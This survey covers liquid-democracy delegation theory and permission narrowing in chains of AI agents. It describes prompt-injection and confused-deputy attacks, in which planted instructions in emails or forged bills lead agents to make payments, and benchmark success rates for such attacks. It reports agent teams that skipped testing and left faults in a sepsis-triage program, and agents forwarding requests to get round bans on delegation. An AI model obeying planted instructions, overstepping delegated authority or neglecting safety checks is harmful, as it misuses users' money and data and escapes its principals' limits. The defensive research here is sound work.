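Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, prove that no *local* delegation rule satisfies both *positive gain* and *do no harm*, even when people delegate only to someone more competent. Under a local rule, each voter decides based on their own neighbours in a social network. Positive gain requires that delegation help in at least some cases. Do no harm requires that any loss become negligible as the group grows: for every ε > 0, the gain must be at least −ε in all sufficiently large groups.

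Delegation can make a group less accurate even when every delegated vote goes to a better judge. Suppose an organisation has 1,001 members. Cleo is right 80% of the time and each of the others 60%. If they all vote directly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is almost certain to be right. If they all delegate to Cleo, the group is right only 80% of the time, because individual mistakes no longer cancel out. Members who know only Cleo can't tell that everyone else is also delegating to her.

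A rule that uses information about the whole network can avoid this. According to Berinsky and colleagues, Kahng and colleagues satisfy both conditions with a central authority that limits how many delegations anyone can receive, directly or through chains. In a group of n voters, the limit must grow more slowly than √(log n), which is only about 3.7 for a million voters, so the guarantee leaves little room for super-voters.

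*A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2019) strengthens the negative result. It shows that natural local rules can do much worse than direct voting, and can also do much worse than giving one person all the votes. It also shows that delegating to less informed voters can considerably improve the group's chance of being right, and that finding the best set of delegations is computationally hard.

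Spreading delegated votes can thus produce more accurate decisions than giving them all to the best judge. Suppose Cleo is right 80% of the time, Ben and Eva 70%, and Dan and Ana 50%. If Dan and Ana both delegate to Cleo, she holds three of the five votes, so the group is right 80% of the time. If Dan delegates to Ben and Ana to Eva, any two of the three remaining voters form a majority, and the group is right 82.6% of the time.

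Berinsky and colleagues reply that these are worst cases and that realistic delegation is less dangerous. In their model, no network restricts who can delegate to whom, and each voter's competence is drawn independently from the same distribution. A voter with competence pᵢ delegates with probability q(pᵢ), and chooses voter j with probability proportional to φ(pᵢ, pⱼ). Voters don't need to know anyone's competence, because these functions only describe how they tend to behave.

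In this model, delegation very probably does no harm in a large group if the largest weight grows more slowly than the group and delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by a fixed amount. Berinsky and colleagues prove that three patterns of behaviour meet these conditions and also produce positive gain, whenever competence varies continuously:

- **Upward delegation:** everyone delegates with the same probability, to a randomly chosen voter who is more competent.
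- **Confidence-based delegation:** less competent voters delegate more often, but choose their delegates at random.
- **General continuous delegation:** everyone delegates with the same probability and is somewhat more likely to choose a competent delegate.

Under the last two patterns, the largest number of delegations any one voter receives grows no faster than log n. Upward delegation still assumes that voters delegate only to better judges, but this does no harm here because they choose from the whole electorate, which spreads their delegations out.

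The researchers then ran six experiments in 2022 with 168 people in groups of 14 to 50. Members of each group already knew one another, unlike the participants in concurrent experiments by Campbell and colleagues. Each task consisted of eight yes-or-no questions on one topic, such as landmarks or upcoming football matches. Participants saw the topic but not the questions, and decided whether to answer themselves or name a colleague to answer for them. They later answered the questions they had delegated, which let the researchers compare the same group with and without delegation. The experiments produced 62 delegation graphs and over 11,000 votes.

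Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases. On the fitted curve, the delegation rate falls from about 60% at a competence of 0.43 to about 36% at 0.88. Participants also tended to choose more competent delegates, although the correlation was only 0.17. Overall, the results favoured delegation over direct voting. In one experiment more than half of the votes went to a single participant, but signs of concentrated power appeared in only one of 32 combinations of group and topic.

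These behaviours fit the favourable models, but the groups had at most 50 members, too few to test a theorem about very large groups. All of this work also assumes that there is a right answer and that voters make their mistakes independently. Many political questions have no right answer, and the Pirate Party data are evidence against independence. Kling and colleagues compared formulas for predicting who could decide a vote, and those that treated voters' opinions as independent did much worse than those that gave all voters a shared leaning. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) restates the "do no harm" and "positive gain" properties for correlated votes.

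### How direct voting interrupts a chain

These theorems assume that a person either delegates or votes. In LiquidFeedback, though, a delegator can still vote directly, and the software suspends the delegation whenever they do. Grossi and Nitsche build a model around this feature and argue that long chains limit the power of super-voters.

Suppose everyone votes directly with probability one half. Ben's vote reaches Cleo only if he doesn't vote, which has a probability of 1/2. Ana's reaches her only if neither Ana nor Ben votes (1/4), and Dan's only if none of the three does (1/8). In general, a vote that is d steps away arrives with probability 0.5ᵈ. When a member t votes, the expected number of votes t casts is therefore

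E[Vₜ] = 1 + Σ 0.5^(dᵢ),

where dᵢ is the number of steps from member i to t, and the sum covers everyone whose delegations lead to t. For Cleo this gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 votes, although she could cast four. However long a single chain becomes, the total stays below 2.

Direct delegations add up much faster than chained ones. If k people delegate directly to t, the expected number of votes t holds is 1 + k/2, or 51 votes for 100 delegations. With 10,000 delegations, the expected number is about 2 if they form a single chain and 5,001 if they are all direct.

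The probability of one half is only an illustration. If everyone votes with probability p, a vote d steps away arrives with probability (1 − p)ᵈ, and a very long chain yields about 1/p votes. The table shows the results for the example with p = 50% and p = 5%.

| Member | Most votes they can cast | Expected votes if everyone votes half the time | Expected votes if everyone votes 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
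| Dan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana | 2 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Ben | 3 | 1.75 | 2.85 |
| Cleo | 4 | 1.875 | 3.71 |

When people vote directly 5% of the time, the chain gives Cleo nearly all the power that critics fear. A very long chain would yield 20 votes at that rate, and 100 if people voted directly 1% of the time. Grossi and Nitsche say in their appendix that a chain can never add more than one expected vote. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026), a different paper from Zhang and Grossi's, supplies the missing condition that members must vote directly at least half the time.

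Pirate Party members voted far less than half the time. The median user cast 8 votes in more than three years, while the system handled 3,565 issues. Among users who received delegations, the median was 64. Many people were active for only part of the period, so these counts don't give exact voting rates. At a rate of 2%, a very long chain would yield about 50 votes.

Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge that people don't all vote equally often. This can help their argument, because people in the middle of a chain have received delegations, and in the Pirate Party such people voted more than others. If Ben, who is just before Cleo in the chain, votes 90% of the time and Dan and Ana vote 5% of the time, Cleo's expected total falls from 3.71 to about 1.29, because the chain is interrupted whenever Ben votes.

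Variation in turnout between issues has the opposite effect. Suppose 90% of members vote on important issues and 10% on minor ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. Average turnout is still one half, but a very long chain yields about 1.1 votes on an important issue and 10 on a minor one. The average is 5.6, well above the 2 that the simple model predicts. Power builds up on the minor issues, which the fewest people follow.

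Even at high turnout, suspension does little to limit the power of hubs, the members with many direct delegations. If everyone votes half the time, a hub's expected weight is halved, but it still grows with every new delegator. The Pirate Party's network was moving towards hubs. Grossi and Nitsche agree that direct delegations are a more likely source of lasting power than chains. They warn that limiting chains could make matters worse, because members would then delegate directly to prominent voters. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence of how members would respond.

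Nitsche also has a stake in the answer, because he co-wrote *The Principles of LiquidFeedback* and the paper defends one of the software's central features. Anyone can check the paper's arithmetic, but independent researchers should test its assumptions about how often people vote and how they react to limits.

The later paper by Grossi and colleagues proves that this measure of power, the expected number of votes, equals *Random Walk Decay centrality*, a measure from network science. It is based on a walker who starts at a random member. At each step, the walker either follows the current member's delegation, with the probability that the member doesn't vote, or stops. A member's power is proportional to the chance that the walker ever reaches them. The better-known PageRank also counts repeat visits, which gives extra power to members whose delegations form a cycle. Computers can calculate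 Random Walk Decay centrality efficiently, unlike earlier power indices for liquid democracy, so a platform could track the distribution of power while a decision is under way.

### Visible and sealed delegations

Showing members who holds the most power might encourage them to delegate to those same people. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) simulates two systems. In the visible system, voters arrive one after another and can see how many delegations each person already has. A voter's chance of choosing someone rises with that number, and an exponent h sets how strongly popularity attracts delegations. In the sealed system, encryption hides all delegations until the count, so popularity has no effect (h = 0).

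In one simulation with 150 voters and chains allowed, Li and Pournaras measured concentration by the *effective number of delegates*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of voting power. Ten delegates with equal shares count as ten, and one delegate with nearly all the voting power counts as about one. Over 15 runs, the visible system ended with about one effective delegate. The sealed system ended with about ten, and its strongest delegate held about 24% of the votes.

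Another simulation, which didn't allow chains, used ballots and survey answers from 222 people who had voted on local projects in the Swiss town of Aarau. The most popular delegate received 14% of the delegations in the sealed system and 64% in the visible one with h = 1.5. When the most popular 30% of delegates didn't vote, 30.2% of all ballots went uncounted in the sealed system and 50.6% in the visible one. Giving every delegator a ranked list of backups and a ballot of their own as a last resort cut the loss to about 3% in both.

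The size of these effects depends on h, which nobody has measured for delegation. Li and Pournaras take 0 to 1.5 as a plausible range because studies of comparable online networks found values in that range. When h is well above 1, one delegate typically ends up with nearly all the votes. Experiments on liquid democracy, including those by Berinsky and colleagues, haven't varied whether participants can see one another's choices. The Pirate Party's rising inequality fits the herding explanation, as does the concentration of votes in DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations, which govern blockchain projects), but neither case includes a comparison system in which voters can't see one another's choices.

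Sealing may also weaken the restraint that Kling and colleagues observed. If super-voters in the Pirate Party were careful because they knew how much weight they carried, delegates who learn their weight only after voting have less reason to be careful. Li and Pournaras don't test this. Their system does reveal every delegation at the count, so members can judge their delegates afterwards.

### Caps, damping and a second choice

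The most direct remedy is to cap the number of votes anyone can hold. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) repeats an objection to this from Behrens and colleagues. If the system refuses Ana's delegation because Ben has reached the cap, she can ask him how he is voting and copy his ballot. Ben then has the same influence as if he held her vote, but the records don't show it. This weakens the practical case for the limit that Kahng and colleagues need for their guarantee.

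*Damping*, which Boldi and colleagues proposed in 2011, reduces a vote's value each time it is delegated. With a factor of 0.9, Dan's vote would be worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, by the time it reached Cleo, and the other 27% or so would be lost along the chain. Grossi and Nitsche's formula is similar, but in their model Dan's vote fails to reach Cleo only when Dan, Ana or Ben casts it. Damping's only effect on direct delegations is to reduce them all by the same factor.

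Gölz and colleagues prefer to let each delegator name two acceptable delegates. The system then chooses between them to keep the largest weight as small as possible. Suppose Ana would accept either Ben or Eva. The system could check who would finally cast her vote in each case, and choose the delegate that leads to the person currently holding fewer votes. Each delegator still has a single representative to hold to account.

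Their model adds members one at a time, and each new member delegates with probability d. If newcomers ignore popularity and name only one delegate, the expected largest weight grows in proportion to tᵈ, where t is the number of members. If they name two and the vote goes to the one with less weight, the largest weight is very likely to be close to log₂(log t) plus a constant. For 10,000 members with d = 0.5, tᵈ is 100, whereas log₂(log t) is about 3. These expressions describe growth rather than exact weights, but the gap is large. Most of the benefit comes from choosing the delegate with less weight, since a random choice between the two hardly helps.

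The remedy stops working when delegators favour popular people too strongly. Gölz and colleagues model this preference with an exponent γ, which plays the same role as h in Li and Pournaras's model. In their simulations with 5,000 members, a second option greatly reduced the largest weight for values of γ up to 1. At γ = 2 it made almost no difference, because 99% of delegators named the same person twice. Nobody has shown that the remedy works for values above 1, although the plausible range runs from 0 to 1.5. Gölz and colleagues couldn't test it on the Pirate Party's delegations, because the party's data protection officer was unable to share them.

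### When one AI agent serves many people

Li and Pournaras extend their warning to voters who delegate to AI. If several voters choose the same model, a single failure or bias affects all their votes. They discuss only voting, so the comparison with permissions that follows is an inference.

Suppose T makes bookings for 1,000 people, each of whom has set a limit of 2,000 euros. Unlike Cleo, who can combine delegated votes to win one decision, T can't combine these limits to spend 2 million euros on one trip. But an attacker who finds an instruction that fools T could use it against every customer, and the total loss could reach 2 million euros even if every individual limit held.

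A thousand agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, so dividing customers among them would give less protection than dividing them among a thousand agents that judge independently. Naming a second agent as an alternative would likewise help most if it ran on a different model.

An agent's authority, however, is not automatically suspended when the delegator acts directly. When Ben votes, Cleo loses his vote and every vote that would have passed through him, but when Ana books a hotel herself, T still has permission to book one unless a program withdraws it. Grossi and Nitsche's formula therefore gives no reason to expect authority to fade along a chain of agents.

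The social pressures that restrain super-voters are also weaker for T. Pirate Party members could see how a delegate had voted on everyone's behalf and withdraw their support. T's customers normally see only their own bookings, so if T starts favouring one hotel chain, Ana may notice an odd choice without learning that T made the same one for 999 other people.

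## Chains of AI agents and the narrowing of permissions

Votes accumulate as they move along a chain of delegations, but permissions for AI agents are supposed to shrink. T delegates payments to P and calendar work to C, which uses D to book rooms. P, C and D don't need all the permissions Ana gave T. Under attenuation, each receives at most the permissions its delegator had.

### The overlap rule

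Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, states the rule exactly. Every agent has a role, which fixes the most it may ever do. When one agent delegates to another, the delegate's scope is the overlap of the delegator's scope and the delegate's role:

S(delegate) = S(delegator) ⊓ S(role of the delegate).

A scope has four parts: resources, types of action, classes of data and forbidden combinations of actions. The symbol ⊓ means that the new scope keeps only the resources, actions and data classes found in both scopes, together with the forbidden combinations found in either. A program outside the agents makes this calculation, so neither T nor P can influence it. For Ana's trip to Lisbon it could look like this:

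| Part of the scope | What T has from Ana | P's role | What P gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Search, book, pay, create events | Pay, refund, set up standing orders | Pay |
| Resources | Ana's calendar for 9 to 13 March, her stored card | Customers' stored cards and bank accounts | Ana's stored card |
| Data | Travel and payment data | Payment and tax data | Payment data |
| Forbidden together | Reading event details and writing to a hotel | Changing a payee's details and paying | Both combinations |

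P can set up standing orders for other customers but not for Ana, because she never gave T that power. If T sends the payment request to C by mistake, no payment is made, because C's role doesn't include payments.

A delegate can't receive a permission that its delegator lacks, so Ana has to give T permission to pay, even though she wants T to leave the paying to P. Her condition that payments go "through P" keeps T from paying directly only if some program checks it.

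Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that under such a rule no chain, however long, permits anything outside the original grant. T's permissions are a subset of Ana's grant and P's are a subset of T's, so P's are also a subset of Ana's grant, and the same reasoning applies to each further delegation. The proof assumes that a trusted program verifies the credential at every hop and checks each action against it.

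The same principle applies to quantities. In Muruaga's model a delegate's ceiling can't exceed its delegator's, and the delegate also inherits whatever the chain has already used:

ceiling(P) − used(P) ≤ ceiling(T) − used(T).

Suppose P has already paid 1,150 euros for the flight. T then asks it to pay for the hotel and sets a ceiling of 1,930 euros for the whole trip, a little below Ana's 2,000. The flight counts toward that ceiling, so P can spend another 780 euros. If P's spending count restarted at zero, it could spend the full 1,930 on top of the flight, and Ana would pay 3,080.

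The inequality compares agents only along a single chain, so two payment agents working for T at the same time could still overspend together. In Wei and Xiong's model, delegates must therefore also reserve money in a shared record before spending it.

### Where votes add up and permissions shrink

Cleo, at the end of the voting chain, can cast more votes than anyone before her, whereas the last agent in a chain has no more of the principal's authority than any agent before it. No source compares the two, but the difference suggests that how much power one delegate can collect is less of a worry in long chains of permissions than in long chains of votes.

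Permissions can still accumulate where two chains meet. C works for both T and M, so it holds permissions from each, and like a super-voter it may end up with more than either of them has. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) limits this problem by tying every token to one session and one delegation chain. Agents outside that chain can exchange messages with C but can't use its token.

Bucci and colleagues want delegates to be able to use permissions from different sources in one request, as people do in ordinary life. A complete ban on combining permissions would therefore go too far, so they suggest adding a little friction to prevent anyone from doing it by accident.

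### Credentials that can only get narrower

An agent that delegates often can't wait for its principal, or for a central server, to approve every hop. *Macaroons*, a kind of token about a decade old, let any holder add restrictions without asking anyone. They rely on a keyed hash, a calculation H that turns a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can work back to the key. Suppose the service that stores Ana's card issues a macaroon to T:

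1. The service computes a code from its secret key k and the token's identifier: c₀ = H(k, id). It gives T the token and c₀.
2. T adds the restriction r₁, "only this hotel, at most 780 euros", and computes c₁ = H(c₀, r₁). It sends P the restricted token with c₁ and keeps c₀ to itself.
3. P can add r₂, "today only", in the same way: c₂ = H(c₁, r₂).
4. When the token comes back with a payment request, the service repeats the whole calculation from k. It accepts the request only if the codes match and the request meets every restriction.

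P can't remove T's restriction because that would require c₀, which P can't recover from c₁. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons in this way for a chain of three agents. An orchestrator limits the token to one area of a company's data, called Projects. A manager agent then limits it to read-only access and passes it to a database agent.

Checking a macaroon may require a shared secret or an online check, as *Vouchsafe* (2026) points out. This is awkward if the hotel, the bank and the airline all need to verify tokens that someone else issued. *Biscuit*, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without being able to create one. It expresses restrictions in a small logic language. *UCAN*, another successor, nests each signed delegation inside the next. *AIP* (2026) proposes a rival to UCAN built on Biscuit, and argues that UCAN tokens grow with the square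 of the chain's length and can't express budgets or time limits. *InterSAGE* (2026) avoids the logic language and reduces each narrowing of permissions to a set intersection and a signature check.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which agents from different companies find and call one another. It gives each agent a signed card that shows who it claims to be, but the card doesn't limit the authority another agent passes to it. Wei and Xiong describe cA2A, which adds credentials that narrow authority as agents pass it on. Speed doesn't seem to be the obstacle to using them, since cA2A's developers checked 5,400 generated chains and verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop.

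The harder problem is that a restriction only works if the service checking it can interpret it. Wei and Xiong show that when a restriction is lost in translation between two systems, the second system always permits the same actions or more. If T's token contains the restriction "refundable rooms only" and the hotel's system has no such category, the system has to refuse the token. Ignoring the restriction would widen P's authority without anyone forging anything.

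### Token exchange

OAuth handles chains differently, through a central server. Under *token exchange*, an extension from 2020, T sends the authorisation server the token it received for Ana's account and asks for a new one for P. The new token can name Ana as the user, P as the agent now acting and T as the agent before it, so the service that receives it can tell that P is acting for Ana. A separate field can state who may act for whom.

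Muruaga notes that token exchange records the chain of agents but doesn't define how the scope should narrow at each hop. The server's policy determines whether it issues a narrower token. Each hop also needs a network request, which *CAPMAS* gives as a reason to prefer macaroons. That request lets the server refuse the delegation, whereas a macaroon's holder can restrict it and pass it on without the issuing service knowing until someone uses it.

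### Limits on passing authority on

A principal may also want to control how far agents can pass on its authority. In AgentCap, a policy sets which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many times. The sample policy for a bank lets supervisors delegate to workers, with a maximum depth of three. A delegate's token covers the same action and resource as its parent's. It can't allow more calls or last longer, and it must allow fewer further delegations, so every chain has to end.

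The tokens grant narrow permissions. The sample permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The recipient must also appear in a source that the policy lists as trusted, so an account number found only in a stranger's email fails the check. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. Both benchmarks mainly test agents working alone, so the evidence on delegation comes from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's own scenarios, in which AgentCap blocked every unauthorised attempt without blocking any legitimate ones.

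Bucci and colleagues think that bans on further delegation make systems less secure. If a delegate T may not delegate to P, T can still give P its own secret, which probably grants more than the one permission P needs, or forward P's requests as its own. Either way, the records don't show that P was involved. Bucci and colleagues would let delegators state a preference against further delegation. They expect most delegates to respect it, but doubt that AI agents will.

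AgentCap partly answers this objection because its gateway checks which agent presents a token and rejects borrowed tokens. But an agent can still forward another agent's request. A depth limit therefore controls which agents can hold authority, but not which agents influence its use. This is less control than a delegator might expect, although a forwarded request can't exceed T's permissions.

### Which standards were final in late 2026

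The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, had finished the general parts, but those written for agents were still drafts:

| Standard or design | Status in late 2026 | What it offers a chain |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Final since 2012 | A token with a fixed scope |
| OAuth token exchange | Final since 2020 | Names the user and the agents; narrowing is optional |
| OAuth Rich Authorization Requests | Final since 2023 | Describes a single transaction in detail |
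| OAuth 2.1 | Draft | Security fixes, but no new rules for delegation |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Draft | Keeps the user's context when an agent acts |
| MCP and A2A | Published by their own projects | Connect agents to tools and to one another; no standard narrowing |
| Macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN | Published designs, not IETF standards | Narrowing at each hop |
| cA2A, AIP, AgentCap and Bounded Agents | Research proposals | Narrowing at each hop, with further checks |

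A company could already combine token exchange with Rich Authorization Requests and have its server narrow every token, but those standards wouldn't require a partner's server to do the same. Surapani and colleagues also warn that the agreement on narrowing among recent proposals rests on intuition and comes from a few early papers, and that nobody has settled how to describe a task precisely enough for machines and clearly enough for users.

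### Bounded Agents

Muruaga's system adds six limits to the overlap rule. They cover the number of delegations, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of actions from different domains and the cost of computing. None of them limits how many euros an agent can spend, so enforcing Ana's 2,000-euro limit would require a separate check on each payment.

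Each resource has a potential damage score between 0 and 1. Muruaga's default weights are 40% for how many people or systems an action affects, 40% for how hard it is to undo and 20% for the sensitivity of the data. An entry in one user's calendar scores 0.14, an email to an outsider 0.78 and a production database 0.88. By default the ceiling falls by 30% at each hop, though the proof guarantees only that it doesn't rise. If Ana's session started with a ceiling of 1, T's would be 0.7 and P's 0.49, so neither could send an email outside the organisation. To allow such emails, an administrator would have to start the ceiling higher or shrink it more slowly.

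Muruaga tested the delegation rules in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops. The system correctly allowed the action in 23 scenarios and refused it in the other 76. This shows that the software follows the model, but not how well the rules would work against attacks that Muruaga didn't think of.

The larger tests used public benchmarks and mostly concern other parts of the system. In one, Muruaga simulated a fully compromised agent by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate step, in 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo. Without protection, 75 to 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the domain, and with protection none did. The system blocked these attempts mainly through its forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair in a test on InjecAgent, the share of attempted data thefts that succeeded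 rose from 0 to 39.9%.

This protection lowered the task completion rate of agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13.9 percentage points under the strict setting, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve risky actions. The guarantees hold only if attackers can't compromise the program that checks permissions and administrators have listed every dangerous combination. The program remembers earlier actions only within one session, so an attacker can read a file in one session and send it in the next.

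### Overlaying Governance

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, store delegations in a graph of relations rather than in the token. The graph holds relations such as "Ana may view this folder" and "Ana has delegated to T", and the system checks it at every request. An agent may view a document only if the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the document belongs to, and a chain of delegations leads to the agent from a person who may view the document.

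They distinguish several kinds of delegation. Under full delegation, T may do anything Ana may do. Scoped delegation covers only some of her resources or actions. Conditional delegation applies only while a condition is true, such as a time limit not having passed or the request coming from within the EU. Depth-bounded delegation allows at most K further hops, so if K = 0, T cannot delegate at all. Group delegation takes effect only when several people approve it, such as two out of three managers.

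Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever an agent gets access, there is a valid chain that starts with a person who has the same access. They also prove that adding agents to an existing system doesn't change its human users' permissions. The first result shows that authority comes from a human, but it doesn't show that authority narrows at every hop, because it doesn't compare P's scope with T's. Whoever writes the policy has to decide what counts as narrower, and Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of this to future work.

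Their experiments measured how long checks took on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds. Adding agents raised the median by at most about a third, but the average more than doubled in the largest cases because a few checks were slow. The chains went at most two hops beyond the first agent, and no test included an attack.

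### Misuse within the scope

Narrowing doesn't stop an attacker who wants something the agent is allowed to do, such as choosing one affordable hotel in Lisbon over another. InjecAgent contains 510 attacks that cause direct harm through an action the agent may take. In Muruaga's tests, 60.4% of them still succeeded with the full system in place. In the AgentDojo test, 18 attacks succeeded. Fourteen of them belonged to the same broad class of action as the user's own task, and 12 of those 14 created a calendar event, which the system classes simply as writing. Limits on individual values, such as the payee in Ana's grant, would catch some of these attacks.

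Longer chains may make such misuse harder to notice. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, meaning the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking. If T slightly misunderstands Ana, and P follows T because the request breaks no rule, each agent acts as an "unthinking router" and passes the mistake on. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are technically safe but ambiguous in context, though they haven't tested how often agents would then interrupt unnecessarily.

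### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. In the classic case, as Bucci and colleagues explain it, Bob runs a service that translates program code and writes the result to a file. Alice may use the service, and she may read Bob's log file but not change it. She tells the service to write her result to the log file. The service writes with Bob's permission rather than Alice's, so it overwrites the log and destroys his billing records.

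Agents are especially prone to this because they read text from many sources and often hold several permissions at once. Surapani and colleagues describe one way this can happen. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the bank pays.

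The overlap rule would stop this if the finance agent, P, could use only the authority it received, because permission to read mail doesn't include permission to make payments. The rule doesn't help if P has authority of its own. Suppose P also has a standing permission to pay Ana's household bills. M, which has no payment permission, reads a forged electricity bill and asks P to pay it. P pays it using its standing permission, so the limits on M don't prevent the payment.

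Capability systems address this by requiring every request to carry the authority it relies on. M would have to present a permission to pay, which it lacks. Bucci and colleagues add that an agent whose permission covers many resources should first narrow that permission to the resource it intends to use, so that nobody can name a resource separately from the permission.

Under Ibrahim and Li's definitions, their check can allow a confused deputy of this kind. Suppose Ben also uses C while C is working on Ana's calendar. If Ben's request makes C read her calendar, the check passes because a valid chain leads from Ana to C. The check accepts a chain from any authorised person, even when C is handling someone else's request. Giving C a separate identity for each user would prevent this.

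### Diluted responsibility

A team of agents can fail even when every agent stays within its scope and nobody attacks, because no agent attends to the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than 1,000 dollars per patient. The agents couldn't meet both targets, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

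Teams of agents made worse choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, and with Claude Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower. Two less capable models had gaps of 1 and 5 points. On another task, which involved a news recommender that had to weigh misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on one task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will do on another task.

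Srinivasan and colleagues then had a language model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they found it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task, the link was weaker and appeared consistently for only one model.

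Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including mutual review and telling each of the eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, worked better. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a safety document written by the manager, which raised the share by 32 points. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

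The coders could already edit files in the shared workspace. The division of tasks held them back, and the experiment didn't vary their permissions. Strict attenuation would also prevent a coder who noticed a fault outside their own task from repairing it. The safety lead had wide authority, which attenuation is meant to avoid.

For Ana, a compromise might be an agent that can read every booking and payment for the trip and stop any of them, but can't spend money itself. Srinivasan and colleagues' lead agent could fix faults as well as find them, so their results don't show whether reading and stopping would be enough.

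## Who loses authority when a delegation is withdrawn

Narrowing limits what each agent in a chain can do, but sometimes Ana will want to end a delegation altogether. Other people or agents may depend on that delegation, and some may also have authority from elsewhere, so it isn't always obvious who should lose which authority.

### Revocation, suspension and expiry

Someone has to decide to revoke a delegation, whereas expiry ends it at a time fixed in advance, as with Ana's travel grant, which ends on 31 January. When a suspension ends, the delegation resumes without anyone having to renew it. Agent permissions can usually be revoked or set to expire, but not suspended.

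If LiquidFeedback didn't suspend delegations, Ana would have to recall hers before each vote she casts herself and delegate again afterwards. Grossi and Nitsche consider this impractical, because delegation is supposed to save members work. With suspension, Ana can join the discussion of a tram line and still leave the final vote to Ben, without having to remember to restore her delegation in time for that vote and every other transport issue.

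### Withdrawing a vote

Suppose Ana recalls her delegation to Ben in the transport chain, which runs from Dan through Ana and Ben to Cleo. Ana takes back her own vote and Dan's. Ben falls from three votes to one, and Cleo falls from four to two, her own and Ben's.

Dan's delegation to Ana remains in force, so her withdrawal also takes his vote away from Ben and Cleo, even though nobody asked him. If Ana votes, she casts both her own vote and Dan's. If she neither votes nor names a new delegate, her vote is lost, and so is Dan's unless he votes himself.

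The result is easy to work out because each member has at most one delegate per issue. Ana's vote had only one route to Cleo, so cutting any link stops it. An agent can receive authority from several delegators, which makes withdrawal harder to define, though no source compares the two cases.

### Withdrawing an agent's permission

Ana has authorised T and M. T delegates to P and C, M also delegates to C, and C delegates to D. If T withdraws its delegation to C, then C and D should keep working, because M still authorises C. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule that gives this result:

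agents that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

G is the network of delegations, and e is the delegation being withdrawn. Reach(G) is the set of agents that can be reached from a trusted starting point, here Ana, by following delegations. The agents that lose authority are those in Reach(G) that can no longer be reached once e is removed. An agent therefore loses authority only if every chain from Ana to that agent used e.

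Existing systems often use simpler methods. One is to cut off the whole branch below the withdrawn delegation. Another is to follow the branch only within one organisation, since a company can usually revoke only the credentials it issued. Suppose a travel company runs T and other companies run the remaining agents:

| Withdrawn delegation | Who should lose authority | Who loses it if the whole branch goes | Who loses it if the cut stops at the travel company |
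|---|---|---|---|
| T to C | Nobody | C and D | Nobody |
| Ana to T | T and P | T, P, C and D | T |
| T to P | P | P | Nobody |

Revoking the whole branch stops M's calendar work for no reason. Revoking only the travel company's authority is more dangerous, because P could keep charging Ana's card after she has dismissed T.

Suppose T and M both withdraw their delegations to C at the same time. Either withdrawal alone would leave C with authority from the other delegator, so a program that checks each one separately and combines the results will wrongly let C and D keep their authority. The program has to remove both delegations from the network before checking who is still reachable, or update the network after each removal.

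The calculation also has to treat each permission separately. If T let C create events and M only let C read free times, C should lose the power to create events when T withdraws, but it can still read free times.

### How far the tests support the rule

Liu and colleagues tested VERA on workflows built with LangGraph. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 500 traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several delegators. The researchers then simulated withdrawals, including 320 that affected an agent with another delegator. VERA preserved the shared agent in all 320 cases, while cutting the whole branch preserved it in none.

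Across 1,960 single withdrawals, cutting the whole branch correctly identified who lost authority 35.7% of the time, and stopping at the organisation's boundary did so 49.0% of the time. Stopping at the boundary missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss should have crossed it. In random networks, working out the effects of two to four simultaneous withdrawals separately and then combining them missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

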